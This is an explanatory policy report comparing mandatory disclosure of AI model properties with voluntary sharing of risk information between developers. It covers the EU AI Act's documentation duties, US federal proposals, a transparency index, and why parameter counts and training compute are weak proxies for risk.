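# Disclosure of AI model properties and sharing of risk information as regulatory tools

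## What are the two tools, and what would make either of them work?

A government worried about dangerous AI models is at a disadvantage because the companies that build them know far more about them than it does. One tool it can use is property disclosure, in which a law requires developers to state facts about how they built a model, including its size, the computing power used to train it, and the data it learned from. The other is information sharing, in which developers tell each other, and sometimes officials, about dangers they find, such as a trick that defeats a model's safeguards or a test in which a model gave real help with a weapon. Information sharing is usually voluntary and confidential.

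The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes information that developers have and outsiders lack: the data used in training, the safety problems found during development, and the models' results on internal tests. Companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold this information, including protecting intellectual property and model security. Withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

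Without a rule, developers publish what suits them, and that changes over time. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives two examples. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, its training compute and how the company built the dataset from its technical report on the model. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the data sources for its first LLaMA model, then described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

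### The basic terms

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them, called its architecture. During training, software runs examples through the model, measures how far off the output is, slightly adjusts the parameters, and repeats. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters, which is one reason why, as Bengio and colleagues explain, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Some architectures use only part of the model for any one task, so a parameter count can mean either the total or the number in use at one time.

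Training data is the material the model learns from, such as text, images, audio and video. Developers measure text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on China wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may take in as "un", "believe" and "able".

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, since a bigger model needs more arithmetic for each token. The largest training runs probably passed a hundred trillion trillion FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A billion people, each doing a billion operations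 a second, would need about three years to do that many.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The models that qualify change as newer ones surpass them, which makes the term hard to define in a statute. Some laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply.

### Who learns what

Model properties, such as parameters, training compute, training data and architecture, describe how a developer made the model. Risk information describes what could go wrong with it, such as dangerous capabilities, weaknesses, attacks, failed safeguards and incidents. Either kind of information can go to the public, a regulator or other developers.

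Political debate tends to pair properties with compulsory publication and risk information with private exchange between companies. Nothing forces that pairing. A rule could fill any of these cells:

| | The public | A regulator | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | A summary of the training data on the developer's website | A confidential notice of a very large training run | Advance word to rivals of a model's size or training compute |
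| Risk information | A system card (a document published with a model) that gives the results of safety tests | An incident report, or a periodic report on models in use inside the company | A newly found way around safeguards, sent to rivals' security teams |

EU and Californian law already require a public summary of training data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report details of architecture, compute, data and upcoming training runs only to governments, because these details are commercially sensitive. Developers would share test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should reveal about the capabilities,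 use, safeguards and governance of models they use in-house to automate their own research. Developers could use the list for public system cards or private reports to authorities.

The two rows overlap, as Kolt and colleagues concede. A technique for making a model behave as its developer intends is both a detail of how the developer built it and a safeguard. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite also found that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so a description of the filter discloses a property that bears directly on risk.

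Incident reporting should be distinguished from information sharing, though people often lump the two together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains the difference well in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions and deals with dangers before they cause harm. An incident report goes one way, to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. The Forum also wants those definitions kept narrow. That advice deserves some discounting because the Forum's members would have to do the reporting, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

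### How each tool should reduce harm

The most careful account of how disclosure works comes from outside AI. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied American rules on such things as food labels and toxic pollution, and found that a successful rule sets off a cycle:

1. A disclosure rule takes effect.
2. Companies release information they would otherwise have kept.
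3. The people it concerns notice it and weigh it.
4. They change what they do.
5. The companies notice the change.
6. The companies respond, ideally in the way the lawmakers hoped.

Disclosure has to work through many steps to change what a company does. A ban or a tax sends the company a clear signal, but a disclosure rule leaves it to work out what its customers, investors or neighbours are unhappy about, and then to decide whether to respond.

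For AI models, the public version of this cycle is particularly weak at the fourth step, because customers can punish a developer only if they have a better one to switch to. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can get. A customer who objects to one company's data will find that the other products were trained on much the same data.

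Filing with a regulator works more directly, because a regulator doesn't need to take its business elsewhere to influence a developer. If a developer must report a training run far larger than any before it, officials can read the filing, ask for tests of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and, if the law gives them the power, delay the release until they are satisfied. This requires officials who can understand the filing and keep it secret. Kolt and colleagues call this ability a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop.

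Disclosure can also work before anyone reads it. Fung and colleagues note that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their figures first became public. An AI developer that knows it will have to describe its data might likewise clean up the data first. A disclosure that nobody reads may therefore still do some good, though this would be hard to prove.

Sharing takes fewer steps to work than disclosure does. A developer finds a danger, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), and passes it to other developers. They try the prompt on their own models, and where it works they block it, add it to their tests or watch for people using it. The finding is useful to them because models from different companies can share weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar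 ways. Developers don't have to wait for customers or a legislature to act, and the engineers who send and receive the information have the same problem to solve.

There is some sign that this happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that these supported efforts to make their models safer. But the Forum is describing its own programme, and it names no specific flaw that a member fixed as a result.

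Information sharing can fail at the first step if the developer that finds a danger doesn't report it. The Frontier Model Forum explains that companies withhold information when they fear that disclosure will lead to a penalty or lawsuit, or help a competitor. Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity as an incentive, so that only developers who contribute information receive any. This deals with free-riders, but it also cuts off developers who refuse to join, whose models may most need fixing.

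Sharing can also fail after the information arrives. A company that learns of a danger in its own model may not act on it, because dealing with it may mean delaying a release, which could lose customers. Voluntary sharing alone gives nobody the authority to make the company act. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, finds that a gap in information sharing remains at the frontier of AI. It calls for a dedicated organisation with clear rules and day-to-day operations in place of high-level promises to cooperate.

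### Four tests

Disclosure rules disappoint often enough that nobody should assume they work. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen such policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it should have helped. Shen and colleagues find similar trouble in the rules on AI training data: the required facts don't match the stated goal, nobody enforces accuracy, and developers carry on as before. Four questions cover most of these failures, and they apply to sharing as well:

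1. Does the information bear on risk?
2. Can anyone check it?
3. Does it reach someone who can act on it?
4. Does the developer's conduct change as a result?

The relevance of information about a model can be hard to judge. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, and developers can compensate for unrepresentative data by giving more weight to under-represented examples during training. A regulator that asks about the data to find out whether a model treats some groups unfairly could therefore be misled even by an accurate answer.

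The two tools differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can verify the information. Someone outside the company usually has only the finished model, and questioning it will not reveal whether the people in its training data consented or what the workers who labelled the data earned. Some risk information is easier to check. Whoever receives a jailbreak can largely verify it by running it, but if a company reports a near miss inside its own laboratory, others mostly have to take its word.

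Whether a disclosure reaches the right reader depends partly on its design. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises lawmakers to consider who is best placed to use the information. Ordinary customers seldom are when disclosures are long and technical, and Shen and colleagues would write these for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can explain them to others. There is also good reason to keep some risk information off public websites, since publishing a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it makes it available to attackers.

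A disclosure system should be judged mainly by whether it changes conduct as intended, and a heavily used system can still fail that test. Fung and colleagues distinguish rules that have effects from rules that are effective. The United States, for example, introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. If shoppers ignore the label, it has no effect. If they use it to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, it has an effect but does little to prevent heart disease. The policy begins to be effective only if enough shoppers choose cookies low in saturated fat. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) recounts that many shoppers used the label to try to lose weight rather than to avoid the diseases the government was targeting.

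### Purposes other than safety

Many of lawmakers' reasons for wanting to know how a company built a model have little to do with catastrophic risk. Copyright owners want to know whether the developer used their work, and individuals want to know whether it used their personal data. Competition authorities may care which companies control scarce data or chips. People concerned with energy and climate can use training compute to estimate roughly how much electricity the training used. Shen and colleagues also raise the pay and conditions of the workers who label data, and the question of whether the training data included the test questions, which would make the model's scores unreliable.

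These purposes require different facts. In Shen and colleagues' scheme, a general description of the data is enough to show that it contains personal information. But a person who wants to know whether the data includes her own name, or a novelist who wants to know whether it includes her book, needs a way to submit a query and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer such a service. An official who wants to know whether a model can assist with a cyberattack needs test results, because neither the description nor the query would help.

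A disclosure rule can serve one purpose well and fail another, so judging "transparency" in general is close to meaningless. Shen and colleagues advise legislators to settle on a clear objective and choose the disclosure that fits it. If a law vaguely invokes copyright, privacy and safety all at once, developers will not know what their disclosures are for, and the legislature will be unable to tell afterwards whether the law worked.

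## Which model properties must developers disclose, and who sees them?

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires a public label stating how many parameters a model has. The EU requires developers to record the parameter count, along with much other information, but under its code of practice they give the exact figure only to a regulator, on request and in confidence. Companies that build products on the model get a rough size, and the public gets a summary of the training data. In the United States, developers of the largest models had to report to the federal government from 2023 until January 2025, and no general federal duty has replaced that requirement.

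### The EU's four duties

Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* tells developers of general-purpose AI models to:

1. keep technical documentation about the model, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
2. give information to companies that build on the model;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
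4. publish a summary of the training data.

These duties apply wherever the developer is based. The compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026) points out that they cover a US company that lets Europeans use its model over the internet. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on "systemic risk".

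Two annexes to the Act set out what the first two duties cover. Annex XI lists the contents of the documentation for authorities. In *Annex XI*, Prighter's copy of the official text, the general description of the model includes "the architecture and number of parameters". Later items, shown in the copy on the legal reference site Springlex, include the number of data points in the training data, how the developer obtained and selected them, the training compute, the training time and the model's energy consumption.

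The list for companies that build on the model is shorter. The European Commission's *Annex XII* also includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the type and origin of the training data, and practical details such as the maximum size of inputs and outputs. It sensibly leaves out training compute and energy, since a company building a customer-service product, for example, needs to know how much text the model can take in at once but has little use for the developer's electricity consumption.

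### Who gets which figure

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies how precise the figures must be, which the annexes don't. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Model Documentation Form has a tick-box beside each item for each kind of reader. The table shows how the Form treats the main properties, and the last column shows what the Act makes public.

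| Property | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Total, to at least two significant figures | One of eight size ranges | One of eight size ranges | Nothing |
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same description | Same description | Nothing |
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing |
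| Training time | Days elapsed and days of chip use | One of four ranges | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amount of data | To at least two significant figures | To at least one significant figure | Nothing | In general terms, in the training-data summary |
| Types and sources of data | Categories, and how the developer obtained the data | Same as the AI Office | Categories only | In general terms, in the training-data summary |
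| Cleaning and filtering of data | General description | Same description | Same description | In general terms at most |

The size ranges are wide. One runs from 100 billion to 500 billion parameters, and the top range covers everything above 1 trillion. A company choosing between a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and one with 5 trillion would see the same size range for both.

Disclosing a range may not satisfy the Act, because Annex XII says that these companies should receive the number of parameters. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a court could take a stricter view. In practice, though, a developer that fills in the Commission's own form has little reason to worry.

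The architecture description is even less informative. The Form's example of an adequate answer is "a transformer architecture", the design that most large language models use. The AI Office and national authorities also get a description of the main design choices, for which the Form recommends only 100 words.

Many developers rent their chips. If the company supplying the computing power hasn't provided the information needed to estimate the energy used in training, the developer may write "N/A" for that figure but should say what information is missing.

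A tick in the AI Office's column means that the Office can request the information, not that it already has it. Developers must complete the documentation by the time they release the model and keep each version for ten years after release, but they only have to hand it over when the Office asks. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at that moment. National authorities must request information through the Office. Whoever receives the information must keep it secure and protect any trade secrets.

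Developers should give companies that build on the model their share of the documentation without waiting for a request. These companies can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation.

### The threshold that triggers a notice

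Parameter counts also play a small part in deciding which models the Act covers. One of its recitals, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, treats a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. Under the working test in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical of models with a billion parameters.

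A second threshold, a hundred times higher, matters more for safety. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance to public health or security. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also describe the evaluations and their results in its technical documentation.

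RiskTemplate explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. This is the main case in which a developer must disclose a model's properties to an EU regulator without being asked. The notice may come during training, which gives officials a chance to ask questions before release. The largest training runs are now probably at least ten times the EU's threshold.

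### What the Commission can do with the information

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date on, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) sets out the main parts of that power: Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations of a model, and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

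The AI Office started using these powers quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office, recalls a very cooperative approach up to August and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

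Evaluating a model is a good way to check a developer's account of what it can do, but a poor way to check how much computing power or data went into it. To verify those facts, the Office has to compare documents or hear from someone inside the company. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. Insiders may turn out to be the best check on reported properties, though it is too early to say.

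Martino Lena sees a different weakness in the Code, which lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so they can comply while revealing little. One example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test of dangerous abilities doesn't show whether the model is unable to help or merely unwilling. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's abilities, to avoid missing one. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but objects that nothing requires OpenAI to present it as a choice. The proposed remedy is for the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare companies' decisions.

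The criticism applies mostly to safety tests, and less to the properties in the table. Developers have little room for judgement when they report a parameter count. They have somewhat more with training compute and energy, which they may have to estimate, so the Form covers the method of measurement as well as the figure.

### The American duty that lapsed

The United States briefly had a reporting duty for the largest models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about:

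- their training activities, and how they protected these against theft and attack;
- who owned and held the model's trained parameters;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

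The order required developers to report both model properties and risk information, and all of it went to the government. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included having at least tens of billions of parameters, but this only determined which models the order covered and did not give the public a right to know a model's parameter count.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Few if any models had crossed the high threshold by then, so the duty ended at about the time it would have begun to have much effect.

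### What Congress is considering

The US has no general federal duty to disclose model properties, though several members of Congress have proposed one. Representative Don Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, introduced in March, comes closest to a public label for models. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, to write rules for publicly disclosing facts about training data and algorithms. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the computing power used to train and run the model among the required facts. That would go further than the EU, which keeps compute figures confidential.

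H.R. 8094 would cover models with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, and those whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill. The disclosures would appear on the company's website and on a central FTC site, according to Congress.wiki. Companies might redact so much that researchers learn little, the same page warns. The bill creates no new penalties and relies on the FTC's existing powers. Congress.wiki recorded no progress on it after the day Beyer introduced it.

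In September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed a bill under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The bill is called the AI Systems Transparency Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Companies would disclose information about user data, safeguards and risks, according to Walter (2026), *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*. Most of that is risk information. In an earlier letter about model and system cards, which Senator Britt's office published, the same four senators argued that such information helps outside evaluators assess a model's risks.

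Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Would a federal law cancel the states' rules?

Mandatory disclosure rules in the United States currently come mainly from the states. California, for example, requires a public summary of training data and makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A federal law that barred such rules could reduce disclosure, depending on what it replaced them with.

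Several federal proposals would set national rules for AI models and limit state ones. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

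Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations in a letter to the Senate opposing such a trade. They asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it. They also argued that the companies' voluntary transparency will remain inadequate without binding safety standards and independent audits.

That is a more demanding position than the one its spokesman took in arguing for Beyer's bill in the spring. He said then that transparency would encourage companies to "race to the top" on safety and privacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The two positions are compatible, but the letter's signatories put much less weight on disclosure alone and cite the summer's incidents as a reason for tougher rules.

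Congress has not settled the matter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer in early December, compared three major bills on frontier AI, including a revised version of Trahan's. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. The newer proposals thus seem to leave states more authority than the summer drafts did, though negotiators could still restore an override.

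### What developers publish without compulsion

Because the law requires so little of this information to be public, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. The best measure of that is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about each company's most important model or its practices. The indicators cover how the company built the model, the model itself and its release, and what happens once people use it. Twenty concern data and nine concern compute, including the energy, carbon and water that training used.

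The researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves, using AI agents to help search and checking the agents' findings by hand.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see no reward for a very good one. The subjects companies were most secretive about included training data, training compute, how people use the models, and what effects the models have. The EU's Form reserves largely the same facts for regulators.

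The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but changes to the index make this trend hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored below the average. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the average of the other nine at about 49, which is still lower than 58 but makes the drop about half as large.

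Some of the decline is certainly real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, and it estimated the energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, even though its overall score was among the three highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies that the index has scored every year, these two had ranked highest and now rank lowest.

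The index is a limited guide to safety. A company earns one point for publishing its organisation chart and one for publishing the level of risk at which it would act, so it can score highly without revealing the most important things. Scores also depend on effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers scored considerably higher.

Parameter counts are a partial exception to the secrecy, because anyone who downloads an openly released model can count its parameters. But an open release doesn't reveal how much computing power or what data went into the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release models openly, and their average score was only 30.

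Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these subjects, and the EU's Code may not improve it either. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they said more about matters such as their usage policies. The researchers finished scoring within a few months of the Code's publication, which was too soon to judge its effect. Even full compliance might not show up in later editions, because a developer could give the AI Office every figure on the Form and publish none of them.

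## How much do parameter counts and training compute say about risk?

An official who knows a model's parameter count and training compute can make a fair guess at how capable it is compared with other models of the same year. Both figures are poor guides to how dangerous the model is, though training compute is the better of the two.

### Calculating training compute

Developers and researchers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

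C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains where the six comes from:

1. The model processes a token and makes a prediction. For each parameter, the computer does one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations.
2. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter, because the computer must calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also on the values passing through the model.
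3. The total is six operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the compute for the whole run.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the arithmetic that relates each token to the ones before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same approximation because the omitted computation was a small share of the total in the models it covered.

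Meta published both figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which dates from July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, which is almost four times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has a mixture-of-experts architecture, which divides much of the model into parts called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the answer depends heavily on which parameter count goes into the formula:

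- with active parameters, 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- with total parameters, 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The results fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. The lower result is correct because it counts the arithmetic the chips did. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same convention.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complained that the rules of the time didn't specify how to treat mixture-of-experts models, and recommended counting the compute for every expert because the model's performance depends on all of them. The calculation with active parameters already does this, because it adds up the compute for all the tokens, and different tokens go to different experts. Using the total parameter count would include operations that were never performed.

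A public label that gave only total parameters would therefore mislead. DeepSeek-V3 would look considerably bigger than Llama 3.1, which took more than eleven times as much compute to train. The number of tokens can mislead a reader just as badly if the label omits it:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
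| Qwen3-1.7B (2025) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| DatologyAI 8B (2026) | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |

The GPT-3 figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and the others from *UberWeb*. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3 but took more compute to train. The small DatologyAI model from 2026 has nearly five times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B but took about an eighth as much compute.

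Developers can also lower a model's parameter count after training by removing some of its parameters, a technique called pruning. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that pruning doesn't necessarily make a model less capable or less risky. Training compute already reflects the number of parameters, so they see little reason to regulate by parameter count as well.

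### Why compute became a stand-in for capability

Regulators took an interest in compute mainly because of scaling laws, which are patterns researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute rises, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a fairly smooth curve. Models with lower loss also tend to do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

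The three Llama 3.1 models are a good example of the pattern because Meta trained them in much the same way, on about 15 trillion tokens each. The scores are percentages from Meta's paper, and the compute figures come from the formula.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
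| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8 | 46.7 | 51.1 |

Models trained with more compute scored higher on every test, but with diminishing returns. The ninefold increase in compute from the smallest model to the middle one added about 14 points in science, and a further sixfold increase added about 4.

The increases between early generations of OpenAI's models were much larger. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield explains that regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but governments wanted a stand-in because developers often discover those abilities only after training a model, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have stolen the model or used it to do harm. Developers do know, before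 a training run starts, roughly how much compute it will take.

Belfield's case assumes that the scaling laws continue to hold, and he concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken it.

### What has weakened the link

Such improvements have come steadily. One is better data, since removing duplicates and low-quality text lets a developer get the same performance from a shorter training run. Hooker tracked the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer on a public leaderboard and found that their average score rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These examples show how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date, though they are stronger evidence against relying on parameter counts than against relying on compute, because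 a small model may have had a long training run.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability without the compute needed to learn it from scratch. Meta similarly used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the two smaller ones, so the gaps in the table would probably have been wider without this.

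Reinforcement learning has had an even larger effect. A model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers use it in post-training, which comes after the pre-training stage in which the model learns to predict text. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier generations, each roughly a hundred times larger than the last. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks such as coding.

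Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made more post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that previously needed $200 million and $2 million.

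Those figures are rough outside estimates, and the finding covers only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its annual spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs. Still, the case shows that a better model can take less training compute than a worse one from the same company, which is a problem for a fixed compute threshold.

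A system can become more capable without further training by using more computation when it runs, either to reason at greater length or to make many attempts and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could lift a model below a threshold to the level of those above it, but acknowledges that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of the extra computation if given 100,000 times the usual amount. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that compensates with more computation in use, though these figures are illustrative and not measured.

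Tools and longer prompts can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. A model with a search engine, or with a long technical document in its prompt, can do things that it could not do from memory. Hooker gives the worrying example of a user who supplies sensitive biological data in the prompt.

These methods also spread abilities quickly. Epoch AI found that models anyone can download and run on a personal computer reach the level of frontier models in less than a year. A threshold may identify the first model with a dangerous ability, but a smaller model well below the threshold could have the same ability within months.

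### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would be an incomplete measure of risk. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Parameter counts and training compute don't reflect a model's safeguards. Hooker imagines two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one without it is much more likely to help a criminal. Risk also depends on how people can access the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Once it has released the parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and further training can remove protections built into the model.

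Risk also depends on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves. The same model may be more dangerous to a hospital with old software than to a bank with a large security team. Greater capability can also reduce some risks, because a better model may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler found no data showing whether these reductions outweigh the added danger.

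Compute thresholds are particularly hard to apply to biological models. Specialised biological models generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose ones, and the lapsed US executive order set a lower threshold for them. Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the lower threshold about sixfold without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

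### The dispute over thresholds

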